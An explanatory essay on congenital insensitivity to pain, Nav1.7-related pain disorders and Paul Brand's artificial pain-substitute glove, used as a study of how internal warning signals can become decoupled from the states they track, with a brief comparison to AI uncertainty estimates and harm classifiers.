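# What congenital insensitivity to pain and chronic pain teach about internal proxy signals

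## Pain as a signal that stands in for injury

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, who are born unable to feel it, can burn or cut themselves without any warning to stop. People with some forms of chronic pain go on hurting long after an injury has healed, or hurt when no examination can find an injury. Pain ordinarily tracks the state of the body's tissues, but in these conditions it fails to, in opposite directions. Engineers now build internal warning signals into artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as uncertainty estimates and detectors of harmful requests. The two conditions raise the question of whether these signals can fail in similar ways, and how anyone would notice.

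*Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* describes congenital insensitivity to pain as a group of rare genetic disorders in which a person does not perceive stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. Nesse and Schulkin (2019) write in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* that damage accumulates, especially in the skin and joints, and leads to deformity and early death. Some of this damage has external causes, but some comes from keeping still, because people who feel no discomfort lack the urge to make the small movements that relieve pressure on skin and joints.

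Chronic pain is pain that persists or recurs for more than three months. Much of it has a continuing physical source, such as an arthritic joint. But *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia and chronic low-back pain among the conditions in which people may hurt without any demonstrable damage, and adds that pain after an accident can continue after the injury has healed.

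### Nociception and pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and transmission of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, whereas pain is an experience. Since 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either goes with actual or potential damage to tissue or resembles an experience that does. The words about resemblance are important because they allow for pain in a person with no tissue damage. The IASP's 1979 definition referred to experiences described in terms of such damage, and critics objected that this seemed to require speech. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasoning of the task force that changed the definition. In its notes to the new wording, the task force states that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and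 that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons.

General anaesthesia separates nociception from pain. An unconscious patient feels nothing, but nociceptive input still activates the nerve pathways to the brain, and *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation* warns that blood pressure and heart rate can rise if the anaesthetist does not control that input. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* also lists reflex withdrawal of a limb among the consequences of nociception that do not necessarily imply felt pain.

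People who are fully awake can also be injured without feeling pain, or feel pain without being injured. Beecher (1946), in *Pain in men wounded in battle*, questioned soldiers with severe wounds, such as compound fractures or a penetrated chest, and included only men who were mentally clear and not in shock. Of those he asked within twelve hours of being wounded, 32 percent reported no pain and another 25 percent only slight pain. ASRA's *Understanding Neuroplastic Pain* (2026) retells the opposite case, in which a nail went through a construction worker's boot. He was in so much pain that he needed narcotics and sedation, but the nail turned out to have passed between his toes. This single case report shows that severe pain can occur without injury, but not how often it does.

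Researchers disagree about whether pain can occur without nociception. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025), in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, hold that it can, and give phantom limb pain as their example. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, reply that nobody has confidently demonstrated such a case, and that nociception is necessary for pain but not sufficient. Part of the disagreement is about what "nociception" means. Cohen and colleagues want the term to cover the activation of a wider system, including immune elements as well as nerves, so that it applies to patients who hurt without evident tissue damage. Both sides accept that pain and damage don't always occur together, but they disagree about where along the pathway the mismatch begins.

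### From receptor to behaviour

The pathway starts when heat, cold, pressure or a chemical acts on the endings of specialised nerve cells called nociceptors. Channels in the cell membrane convert the stimulus into a change in voltage, and sodium channels turn that change into a train of nerve impulses, as *Canonical Transient Receptor Potential (TRPC) Channels in Nociception and Pathological Pain* describes. Two kinds of fibre carry the impulses. *Decoding Pain* associates the insulated Aδ fibres with fast, intense pain and the uninsulated C fibres, which are the majority, with slow, aching pain. Both end in the dorsal horn, a region of the spinal cord where the signal crosses its first synapse.

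Nerve cells in the dorsal horn excite or inhibit one another, and the signal they send to the brain reflects the balance between them. Several parallel tracts carry this signal to the brainstem and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that filters and combines sensory input. From there it travels to wide areas of the cortex. Van Strien and Hollmann emphasize that no brain region deals exclusively with pain. Other pathways run down from the brainstem to the dorsal horn and can damp or amplify the signal before it reaches the brain. Stress can trigger the damping, which probably explains some of what Beecher saw.

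The signal can trigger reflexes and shifts of posture without the person's awareness. Felt pain also leads the person to guard the injured part, rest it, ask for help and avoid the same danger next time.

### Proxy signal and target state

The brain receives nerve impulses, combines them with visual information and expectations, and acts on the result without observing the tissue directly. Pain is in this respect a proxy signal, an internal quantity that a system acts on in place of a state it cannot observe directly. The state the signal is supposed to track, here tissue damage, is its target state. Decoupling is the loss of the statistical or causal link between the signal and its target state.

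Ramne and Sensinger (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences*, write this arrangement as an equation. The true level of damage is a hidden variable, and perceived pain is the brain's estimate of it. In the simplest version of their model,

perceived pain = expected pain + K × (sensory input − expected pain), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the uncertainty of the expectation and R the uncertainty of the sensory input, both as variances. If the input is precise, K is close to 1 and pain follows the nerves. If the input is noisy, K is close to 0 and pain follows expectation.

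An estimate of injury matters because the patient has to act on it. In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) model a patient who does not know whether an injury is still there and assigns that possibility a probability between 0 and 1. The patient goes out for groceries when the probability is low enough and rests when it is high enough. In between, it is worth probing the injury, even if doing so causes some pain. Starting with too low a probability leads to further harm, and starting with too high a probability leads to needless protection.

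*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) discusses why schools, markets and science rely on proxies. Decisions require ranking the options on a single scale, using limited time and information. The same limits apply to pain, since a hand must leave the stove before anyone can examine the skin. Competitors in a market also learn to exploit the proxy, which has no obvious counterpart in the pain of a sprained ankle.

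### Misses, false alarms and the likelihood ratio

Suppose 1,000 people each put weight on a sore ankle, and 100 of the ankles are injured. Each person either feels a sharp pain or does not. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented numbers | Ankle injured (100 people) | Ankle sound (900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pain | 80 correct warnings | 90 false alarms |
| No sharp pain | 20 missed detections | 810 correct silences |

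A missed detection is the target state without the signal, and a false alarm is the signal without the target state. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal when the target state is present divided by its probability when the state is absent. Sharp pain occurs in 80 percent of injured ankles and 10 percent of uninjured ones, so the ratio is 8. Multiplying the initial odds of injury, 100:900, by 8 gives the odds for someone with sharp pain, 800:900, or a probability of about 47 percent. More than half of the people in pain are therefore uninjured, even though the signal is fairly good, because injured ankles are uncommon in this group. The absence of sharp pain is also informative, since only 20 of the 830 people without it, about 2 percent, have an injury.

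If an alarm that never sounds replaced the signal, it would miss all 100 injuries. One that always sounds would catch them all but raise 900 false alarms. The harms are opposite, but with either alarm the estimated chance of injury stays at 10 percent. Each alarm does the same thing whether or not there is an injury, so its output has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information about injury.

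A signal can also vary from moment to moment and still carry no information. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave simulated agents a belief about whether they were in a hidden state labelled "pain". The agents updated this belief from observations labelled noxious or harmless. In the version called normal, a noxious observation has probability 0.8 in the pain state and 0.1 outside it, again a ratio of 8. One such observation raises the belief from about 0.22 to about 0.70. In the version called chronic, the probability is 0.6 in both states. The belief starts at about 0.78, and the model's other settings keep it there whatever the agent observes. Petrowski and Gašić say that neither version represents clinical pain, but the arithmetic shows how a high estimate of trouble can persist in a system that is still receiving and processing observations.

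### Four places where a signal can fail

A fault can lie in any of four places between the target state and the behaviour: the sensor, the interpretation of its output, the threshold at which the signal fires or a response begins, and the signal's authority, meaning how much it changes behaviour and how hard it is to ignore or switch off. Counting misses and false alarms does not show which of these is at fault. The four are divided by function and match anatomy only loosely, and one biological change can affect two of them.

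Congenital insensitivity to pain is, in its best-understood forms, a failure of the sensor. Faults in the gene NTRK1 leave a person without the small nerve fibres that detect noxious stimuli, while faults in SCN9A disable a sodium channel that those fibres need. Patients can still feel something touching them, as *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* notes, but it does not hurt. The rest of the pathway cannot recover information that the fibres never collected, although sight or smell may supply some of it.

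The man with the nail in his boot presumably had working nociceptors and an uninjured foot. His error was one of interpretation, and it was natural because he could see the nail. Controlled evidence also suggests that interpretation affects pain. In an experiment whose data Ramne and Sensinger reuse, volunteers learned to associate one cue with strong heat and another with weak heat. The experimenters then paired each cue with the same two test temperatures. Each temperature hurt more when it followed the cue for strong heat.

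A threshold can be wrong even if the sensor and the interpretation work correctly. If the ankles in the table became more sensitive, missed detections might fall from 20 to 5 while false alarms rose from 90 to 450, which would lower the likelihood ratio from 8 to 1.9. Whether this change is harmful overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Nesse and Schulkin argue that natural selection has often favoured the extra false alarms, which they call the smoke detector principle. The body lowers its threshold through sensitisation, a lasting increase in the response of pain pathways that allows weaker stimuli to produce pain.

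Finally, a signal may be accurate but not affect what a person does. In pain asymbolia, a rare disorder that usually follows brain damage, patients recognise a stimulus as painful but do not mind it. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, quotes the classic description of a woman who never tried to avoid the examiner pricking and striking her, and a later report on six patients who seemed unable to learn protective behaviour. The evidence is thin, with about 30 published cases since 1928 according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. In 2015, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* noted that the lesions in those six patients often spread beyond the insula, the region usually blamed for the disorder, and that no study had replicated the finding. The behaviour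 itself is well described. Unlike people with congenital insensitivity, these patients already recognise pain, so a better sensor would not help them.

A pain signal prevents more injury if it keeps affecting behavior after the harmful task stops. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated the knees of 2,000 floor layers, whose work wears out the joint. Workers with no pain signal lasted until age 55.2 on average. Those who felt the strain, remembered which tasks had caused it and switched to gentler ones lasted until 59.6. Those who felt the same strain but remembered nothing the next day gained only about one year instead of 4.4, because the signal faded whenever they stopped the harmful task and they then went back to it.

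### Three designed signals

AI systems also have proxy signals. An uncertainty estimate is meant to detect wrong answers by rating how likely each answer is to be correct. One test of it is calibration, which is how closely these ratings match the observed frequency of correct answers. An anomaly flag marks an input or event that departs from what a system has learned to treat as normal. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires*, for example, describes a robot that detects faults from errors in its own predictions. A harm classifier scores how likely a request or reply is to be harmful, and the system may refuse based on that score.

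The comparison with pain concerns the function of these signals and leaves open whether an AI system feels anything. The IASP defines pain as an experience, but a signal can stand in for a hidden state and steer behaviour without being an experience. Maass makes the same distinction for the simulated knees, where the pain channel lengthens working life but "nothing affective is implemented".

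## People born without pain, and the gene that can fail in either direction

Researchers learned of the best-understood form of congenital insensitivity to pain through a boy in Pakistan who performed street theatre. At ten, he pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals without feeling pain. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house, before researchers could examine him. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children with similar histories, aged 4 to 14, from three families with roots in northern Pakistan.

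None of the six had ever felt pain in any part of the body. They could feel touch, tickling and pressure, and could tell hot food from cold. When an examiner squeezed the Achilles tendon, pressed a thumbnail into a fingertip or drew blood, they noticed it but did not find it unpleasant. Two had a nerve biopsy, and the nerve looked normal under the microscope. By one convention, doctors call patients with a normal biopsy "indifferent" to pain, but the word better suits people with pain asymbolia, who recognise pain and do not mind it, than these children, who did not know what pain felt like.

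The parents in each family were related, which makes a faulty gene easier to find. Their child can inherit the same stretch of chromosome from a shared ancestor through both parents, and if a gene in that stretch is faulty, the child has no working copy of it. Cox and colleagues therefore checked 400 markers across the genome for a region where every affected child had two identical copies. They found one on chromosome 2, containing about 50 genes. The best candidate was SCN9A, which encodes the main part of Nav1.7, a sodium channel abundant in pain-sensing neurons.

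Each of the three families had a different nonsense mutation in SCN9A. A nonsense mutation puts a stop signal partway through the gene, so the cell makes a shortened protein or none. None of the three mutations appeared in 300 chromosomes from other people in northern Pakistan. Finding three different mutations in the same gene, each in a family with the same rare inability to feel pain, is much stronger evidence that the gene is responsible than finding one would have been. The researchers had no DNA from the boy who performed in the street, but his mother carried one copy of one of the mutations, so he probably had the same condition.

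The researchers then put normal and mutant versions of the human channel into cultured kidney cells and measured the current that flowed when they changed the voltage. Cells with the normal channel passed a peak current of 373 picoamperes per picofarad, a unit that corrects for cell size. Cells without the channel passed 3, and cells with the mutant versions passed 5 or 6, which is no more than background. The experiment shows that the mutant channels do not work, but not where in the nervous system the loss of working channels matters. Cox and colleagues thought the most likely place was the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, though they could not rule out a fault in the brain or spinal cord.

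### How Nav1.7 amplifies a weak stimulus

The inside of a resting neuron is at a negative voltage relative to the outside. Heat or pressure on the ending of a nociceptor lets in positive charge and raises the voltage a little. The neuron fires an impulse only if the voltage reaches a threshold. Some Nav1.7 channels open below that threshold, and sodium flows in through them, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. *Temperature dependence of erythromelalgia mutation L858F in sodium channel Nav1.7* describes this as amplifying stimuli that would otherwise be too weak to fire the neuron. Once an impulse has begun, another channel, Nav1.8, contributes much of the current.

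Nav1.7 suits this role because it is slow to shut off as the voltage gradually rises. Without it, a noxious stimulus still changes the voltage at the nerve ending, but the change tends to fade before it triggers an impulse.

Half the usual number of working channels seems to be enough for a person to feel pain normally. The parents in the Pakistani families reported normal pain. Newton, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies have no pain*, looked for people with one broken copy of SCN9A in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers. They found 723 and detected no difference between these carriers and other participants in chronic pain or painkiller prescriptions. They cite evidence that the current through the channel would have to fall by around 80 percent to relieve pain.

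### A silent channel and nerves that never develop

Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (the inability to sweat) begins in the embryo. The gene NTRK1 encodes a receptor for nerve growth factor, which developing nociceptors need to survive. Without a working receptor, most or all of the small fibres that transmit pain and temperature are missing. The nerves that control the sweat glands also fail to develop, so patients overheat, and an untreated fever can kill them. Many also have an intellectual disability, whereas people whose insensitivity to pain comes from SCN9A mutations usually have normal intelligence.

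McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, found that adults with SCN9A insensitivity also lack nerve endings, so the two groups don't divide neatly into people whose nociceptors don't fire and people who have no nociceptors. They placed fine electrodes in the nerves of three such adults and recorded from 38 C fibres, the slow fibres that include most nociceptors. None behaved like a nociceptor. In skin from the lower leg, two of the three had no nerve endings in the outermost layer, and the third had fewer than normal. This need not contradict the normal biopsies in the Pakistani children, which were taken from the trunk of a nerve, not the skin.

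Some fibres still worked over short distances. Mustard oil on the forearm produced a red flare, which depends on nerve impulses, but the participants felt no pain or itching. Mice without Nav1.7 keep a normal supply of nerve endings in the skin, so the loss is more severe in people. McDermott and colleagues conclude that a drug blocking the channel in an adult is unlikely to reproduce that loss. By the same reasoning, restoring the channel in an adult might not restore pain.

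The body's own opioids may also contribute to the insensitivity to pain. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* reviews experiments in which naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, reduced the insensitivity of mice and people without Nav1.7. In another mouse experiment, losing the channel impaired the ability of C fibres to start impulses even without any contribution from opioids. The two mechanisms can coexist, and their relative importance in patients is unsettled. Naloxone might help doctors locate an injury, but GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a clinical reference, warns that it could also expose a patient to widespread pain from accumulated injuries.

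### Injuries from infancy to adulthood

The first injuries often come with the first teeth, when infants bite their fingertips, tongue and lips, and sometimes pull out teeth. All six children in the Pakistani families had injured their lips or tongue this way in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Burns are also common. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region of the SCN9A gene* describes a Turkish boy whose condition was discovered at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face and body and he seemed to feel no pain. He later injured himself and fractured his skull several times. According to GeneReviews, a significant number of parents are suspected of abuse because of injuries like these.

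A person who doesn't feel grit or a scratch in the eye may leave it until the cornea scars. The risk depends partly on the gene. People with NTRK1 faults tend to develop corneal ulcers that heal poorly. The SCN9A patients whom Cox and McDermott examined still had a corneal reflex, meaning they blinked when something touched the eye. GeneReviews lists a normal corneal reflex as typical of SCN9A insensitivity but elsewhere describes the reflex as absent in everyone with congenital insensitivity.

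Older children break bones and go on using them. In the Pakistani families, the only clue to a fracture or bone infection was often a painless limp or a limb that the child had stopped using. By adulthood the main problem is Charcot joints, which break down under repeated injury the person does not feel. GeneReviews calls them almost universal and lists the ankles, hips and lower spine as the usual sites. All three of McDermott's patients had them, at ages 31, 34 and 44, and two had already had a joint replacement.

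People with NTRK1 faults need a lot of treatment. In one series, 35 patients had 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013, about ten each. Klaitman, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Living without pain*, counted 1,459 infections among 63 patients over nine years, 81 percent of them in the legs and feet. The absence of pain is only part of the reason. The receptor that is faulty in these patients normally helps skin and bone heal, and many of them also seem to have weak defences against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a wound they do not notice may also heal badly.

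Much of the joint damage probably builds up without any serious accident. Nesse and Schulkin's observation about people who keep too still helps to explain how. Someone with normal sensation who is standing in a queue shifts their weight from foot to foot, usually without noticing the slight discomfort that prompts it. This relieves each patch of skin and cartilage before the pressure does harm. Without the discomfort, the load stays in one place for longer. A person who feels no pain also walks on a sprained ankle as though it were sound. Each episode does little damage, but there may be thousands in a year, while a fall from a roof may happen once or never.

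Parents can stop a child who feels no pain from climbing onto a roof, but they can't prompt every shift of weight. The child can't easily shift deliberately either, because no particular moment seems to require it. The idea that shifting too rarely damages the joints is an inference, since clinical reports record injuries and not how often patients move, but it fits the fact that the damage is in joints that carry weight. GeneReviews recommends swimming and dancing, particularly ballet, to build strength, balance and body awareness.

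### What people can learn without pain

People with the condition learn a lot about pain from others. The older children in the Pakistani families knew which events should hurt and acted as if in pain after a football tackle. GeneReviews reports that people with the condition usually respond normally to other people's pain.

Pain normally makes a child less willing to repeat whatever caused it. A child who feels no pain can learn from other people's reactions to say "ow" after a tackle, but this does not protect the child from the next injury, because the tackle itself was not unpleasant. Cox and colleagues write that people with congenital insensitivity often fail to learn to avoid severe risks, and cite the boy who jumped from the roof. Low intelligence cannot be the general explanation, because parents, teachers and doctors all considered the six children in their study normally intelligent.

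People born without pain can learn to avoid some injuries. The biting injuries in that study all dated from early childhood, so the children either learned to stop or grew out of it. Rini, Irvandy and Pradhea, in *Complications in patients with congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, reviewed 41 published cases of NTRK1 insensitivity and think that close supervision by parents probably explains why three of the patients did not injure themselves. Rules work best for dangers that are visible and easy to name, such as a flame or a high wall, and less well for dangers that differ from safe situations only by degree. A person with SCN9A insensitivity can tell that a drink is hot but not that it is burning the tongue, according to MedlinePlus' *Channelopathy-associated congenital insensitivity to pain*. Rules also can't reveal a hairline fracture, which is one reason GeneReviews recommends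 that parents check a child for injuries every day.

Behaviour seems to affect how well people with congenital insensitivity to pain do. GeneReviews reports that few males with the condition are older than 20 and connects this with risk-taking, including picking fights and extreme sports. It gives no counts, and two of McDermott's three adults were men in their thirties. The difference between the sexes is therefore a plausible clinical impression. If it is real, people who lack the same signal can face quite different risks depending on what else restrains them.

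### Do people born without pain die young?

Many accounts state that people with congenital insensitivity to pain die early, but few give figures. According to MedlinePlus, those with SCN9A faults "may have shorter life expectancies", and Newton and colleagues write that their life expectancy is greatly shortened, but neither source provides data on deaths.

The best figures on NTRK1 come from Klaitman and colleagues. Nine of their 63 patients died between January 2014 and January 2023, which is a high death rate for a group whose oldest member was 33. The known causes suggest that unfelt injury was not solely responsible. Two patients had been in septic shock, which may have begun in a wound. Two others had a cardiac arrest after surgery, probably because the nerves that regulate the heart and blood pressure were also faulty. All the patients came from Bedouin families in southern Israel,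 who have the highest poverty rate of any group in the population, and Klaitman and colleagues think that footwear and hygiene may have influenced the infections.

Rini and colleagues reviewed 41 published cases and found two deaths, both at age 30. The oldest patient was 38. They contrast this with an earlier claim that people with NTRK1 insensitivity rarely live past 25. The review shows that some do, but it is too limited to estimate life expectancy because most of the case histories stop in childhood. The average age at the last recorded visit was 10.9 years.

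There is even less evidence about survival for SCN9A. Cox and colleagues wrote that there was no reported increase in early deaths in the families, but the affected members they examined were all 14 or younger. The boy whose case prompted the study had died at about that age. McDermott's patients show that some people with the condition reach their thirties and forties, but these cases can't establish what proportion do.

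Missing cases could make insensitivity to pain look more or less dangerous than it is. Doctors are more likely to diagnose people who are badly injured, so adults who cope may never enter the statistics. The statistics also miss children who die of an accident or a fever before anyone recognises the condition. Lischka, Eggermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Genetic landscape of congenital insensitivity to pain and hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies* that diagnosis is often late or wrong, and that much of the literature consists of single cases. There is good evidence that NTRK1 insensitivity raises the risk of death, although some of the added risk comes from overheating and unstable circulation. SCN9A insensitivity probably raises the risk too, given the injuries, but good measurements are lacking.

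### Jo Cameron

One woman who did cope, Jo Cameron of Scotland, went undiagnosed until she was 66. She needed only paracetamol after a thumb operation that patients normally find very painful. She had gone through dental procedures and vein surgery without painkillers, and could eat Scotch bonnet chillies in comfort. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her.

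Cameron reached old age with very little pain, but she still got injured. She had broken a wrist without feeling pain, and she often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning. One hip had degenerated severely by the time surgeons replaced it when she was 65, yet she reported no pain from it. Many older people need a hip replacement, but it is unusual for a hip to deteriorate that far without hurting. She said that her wounds healed quickly and left little or no scar, though examiners found multiple scars on her arms and hands.

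Cameron's condition also differs from SCN9A insensitivity in ways that may have helped her. She has a small deletion in a stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT, together with a common variant of the neighbouring gene FAAH. FAAH encodes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects. In mice, loss of the enzyme reduces pain and speeds skin healing. Cameron can also smell, which could partly make up for the missing pain. Most people with SCN9A insensitivity cannot smell, because neurons in the nose also need Nav1.7. Fear probably did not keep Cameron safe, since she reports never panicking, even in a recent road accident.

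### When the same channel is too active

Other mutations in SCN9A make Nav1.7 too active, and one faulty copy of the gene can be enough to cause disease. People with inherited erythromelalgia have attacks of burning pain and redness, mostly in the feet, when they exercise or get warm. In paroxysmal extreme pain disorder, the attacks affect the rectum, eyes or jaw and usually begin in infancy. *Short-lasting unilateral neuralgiform headache attacks with ispilateral facial flushing is a new variant of paroxysmal extreme pain disorder* lists cold wind, eating and emotions among the triggers. None of these normally damages tissue, so the pain falsely signals injury.

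Most erythromelalgia mutations allow the channel to open at a lower voltage, closer to that of a resting neuron. The share of channels that open at a voltage V follows an S-shaped curve:

share open = 1 / (1 + exp((V½ − V) / k)),

where V½ is the voltage at which half of them open and k sets how steep the curve is. For the normal channel, Cox and colleagues measured a V½ of −28 millivolts and a k of 4.9. At −50 millivolts, therefore, about 1 percent of the channels open. If a mutation moved V½ down by 10 millivolts, a figure chosen here only for illustration, about 8 percent would open at the same voltage. A stimulus that used to fade away could then set off an impulse.

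Mutations that cause paroxysmal extreme pain disorder more often affect how the channel shuts. A gate normally blocks the channel soon after it opens, but in the mutant channels it needs a higher voltage to close, so sodium can keep flowing. *Mutations at opposite ends of the DIII/S4-S5 linker of sodium channel NaV1.7* compares an erythromelalgia mutation with a paroxysmal extreme pain disorder mutation in sensory neurons. The first reduced the current needed to trigger an impulse from 188 to 122 picoamperes. The second reduced it to 154, a drop that could be due to chance. Both increased the number of neurons that fired repeatedly during a one-second stimulus.

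Laboratory results like these do not guarantee that a person will have pain. Newton and colleagues collected 58 Nav1.7 mutations from the literature on overactive channels, most of them linked to painful conditions, and found 20 of them among the UK Biobank volunteers. One of the best-studied, I228M, makes neurons fire spontaneously in the laboratory, yet the 1,330 carriers in the analysis were no more likely than other people to have chronic pain (odds ratio 0.97). Newton and colleagues conclude that over a third of the reported mutations probably do not cause pain. Volunteers for such studies are healthier than average, and people with severe childhood pain may not have volunteered, but that would not explain why so many carriers are well. The mutations not found in the volunteers are more likely to cause disease, and they cluster in the parts of the channel that sense voltage, form the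 pore or close it.

Loss and excess of pain can also occur in the same person. *Co‐Occurrence of SCN9A and PRRT2 Variants in a Patient With Paroxysmal Extreme* (Ikeda, Kawashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-year-old girl who, once she could talk, complained of sudden pain in her anus and legs four or five times a day. Yet a bite wound on her tongue at age two did not hurt, nobody noticed her broken shin bone until some time after the break, when she was four, and she did not cry when staff took blood. Three earlier patients with the same SCN9A mutation, I234T, had a similar mixture of symptoms.

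This mutation makes the channel open at far lower voltages than normal. Huang, Mis and colleagues found that the mutation raises the resting voltage of sensory neurons by varying amounts (*Atypical changes in DRG neuron excitability and complex pain phenotype associated with a Nav1.7 mutation*, 2018). A small rise makes a neuron fire more easily, but a large, lasting one can stop it from firing, because sodium channels that have shut off cannot reopen until the voltage drops again. Certain overactive variants of a related channel, Nav1.9, cause congenital insensitivity to pain in much the same way. The same process may explain the girl's painless injuries, although Ikeda and colleagues also consider nerve damage a possible reason for the bitten tongue.

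| Change in Nav1.7 | Effect on pain-sensing neurons | What the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| No working channel | Weak voltage changes die away, and nerve endings are missing | No pain from injury |
| Opens at a lower voltage (erythromelalgia) | Weaker stimuli trigger impulses | Burning pain with warmth or exercise |
| Shuts less readily (paroxysmal extreme pain disorder) | Repeated firing | Attacks in the rectum, eyes or jaw |
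| Opens at a far lower voltage (I234T) | Some neurons overexcited, others probably unable to fire | Attacks of pain, but also painless injuries |

A single component can therefore cause missed detections or false alarms, but an increase in one does not always mean a decrease in the other. With the sore ankles, lowering the threshold reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, whereas the girl with I234T has more of both. Her early attacks were most frequent when she was warm, as in the bath, and she did not notice a broken bone, so her pain is a poor indication of whether she is injured. Carbamazepine, which blocks sodium channels, made the painful attacks subside, but it would not help her notice another fracture.

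## Artificial warning systems for people who cannot feel injury

Most people who cannot feel an injury lost that ability after birth. Leprosy, a bacterial infection, damages nerves both directly and through the immune response and swelling that follow. It often affects nerves near the surface of the body, where the lower temperature helps the bacteria grow, according to *Physical Rehabilitation in Leprosy* in the International Textbook of Leprosy. Hands and feet go numb, while warm places such as the armpit usually keep their feeling. In diabetes, high blood sugar can restrict circulation in the legs and feet, which then also lose feeling. *New Help for Sleeping Legs* (McLeod, 1998) reported that 54,000 Americans a year lost a foot or leg to diabetes. One of them found an ulcer on his heel only after the infection had reached the bone.

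Engineers have tried since the 1960s to build a replacement for pain for people who cannot feel injury. They found that a device had to detect pressure and heat and also get the patient to act on the warning.

### How Paul Brand traced lost fingers to unnoticed injuries

The British surgeon Paul Brand went to India in 1946 and soon began treating people with leprosy. The International Leprosy Association's *Dr Paul Wilson Brand* recounts that people then generally believed the disease made hands and feet rot away. In *Pain the Gift Nobody Wants*, his memoir with the journalist Philip Yancey, Brand (1993) describes what made him doubt this. Fingers kept shortening in patients whose infection had gone. One patient, Sadan, had surgical wounds on his hands that healed on schedule, but the ulcers on his feet stayed open through months of treatment. One day Brand spent half an hour cleaning an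 abscess on the ball of Sadan's foot, then watched him walk away without a limp, putting his full weight on the wound.

Brand's team began putting ulcerated feet in plaster casts, and even the most stubborn ulcers healed within three or four months. Leprosy patients in casts healed as quickly as patients without leprosy, which is hard to explain if the disease itself makes flesh decay.

Some patients injured their fingers more often after successful hand surgery, because they could do more with them. Brand asked about 25 teenage boys to help him find the cause of every new wound. A carpenter had hammered all day with a splinter in his palm. Another boy had blisters on his knuckles each morning because he brushed against the hot glass of a lamp when he turned it off at night. Some patients woke with part of a finger missing, and one who sat up to watch saw a rat gnawing a sleeping boy's hand.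 The group learned to explain about 90 percent of the wounds, and after a year no boy's finger had shortened.

Brand had no comparison group, and the boys also received splints, safer tools and constant attention. He concluded that all the tissue loss was preventable, which goes slightly beyond his evidence because one wound in ten had no known cause. But his main claim has held up. Papagiannis writes in *Paul Brand and the myth of rotting flesh* that Brand took years to persuade other doctors, but that doctors worldwide eventually accepted the claim.

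Vigilance could therefore partly replace pain, but it had to be constant. Raman, one of the most careful boys, went home to Madras for a weekend without the cat that normally guarded his bed. On the first night, a rat chewed his left index finger. On the second night, he sat up with a stick to catch it, fell asleep at about four in the morning and burned his right hand on a lamp.

### The glove and the rusted bolt

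In 1966 Brand moved to the US Public Health Service's leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, where he won a government grant for "A Practical Substitute for Pain". Brand thought nobody had tried to build one before, although *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (1969) describes a similar effort from those years. His design had sensors for the fingertips and soles, wires to carry their signals, and a device to alert the patient. Engineers at Louisiana State University made the sensors, which were metal discs smaller than a shirt button. Pressure changed their electrical resistance and triggered a current.

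The team struggled to decide how much pressure should set off the alarm. A glove has to allow a firm grip on a fork but not on broken glass. The same pressure can also be safe or harmful depending on how long it lasts. The Carville team had found that one pound per square inch could damage skin if it continued for hours, and that repeated ordinary footsteps could too. Brand estimated that inflammation makes a finger with normal feeling ten times as sensitive, but his sensors had fixed settings. The team settled on a compromise, so the alarm was bound to miss some dangers even when it worked perfectly.

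The warning system seldom worked perfectly for long. A sensor cost about $450 and tended to fail after a few hundred uses, so a long walk around the hospital grounds could wear out a $2,000 sock. Short circuits set off false alarms. Patients began to worry more about protecting the sensors than protecting themselves.

The first version warned patients through a kind of hearing aid, which hummed at normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing sound at real danger. A patient who was turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the piercing sound, assume the glove was giving another false alarm and keep turning. Flashing lights worked no better. The team then taped a small coil to the armpit, where patients could still feel, and had it deliver a harmless but painful electric shock. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to see the shocks as punishment for breaking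 a rule, and resented them.

Brand dates his loss of hope to an afternoon in the hospital workshop. Charles, one of the most conscientious volunteers, was trying to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. He put his weight behind the wrench and jerked back when the shock hit him. He thought for a moment, reached under his shirt and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

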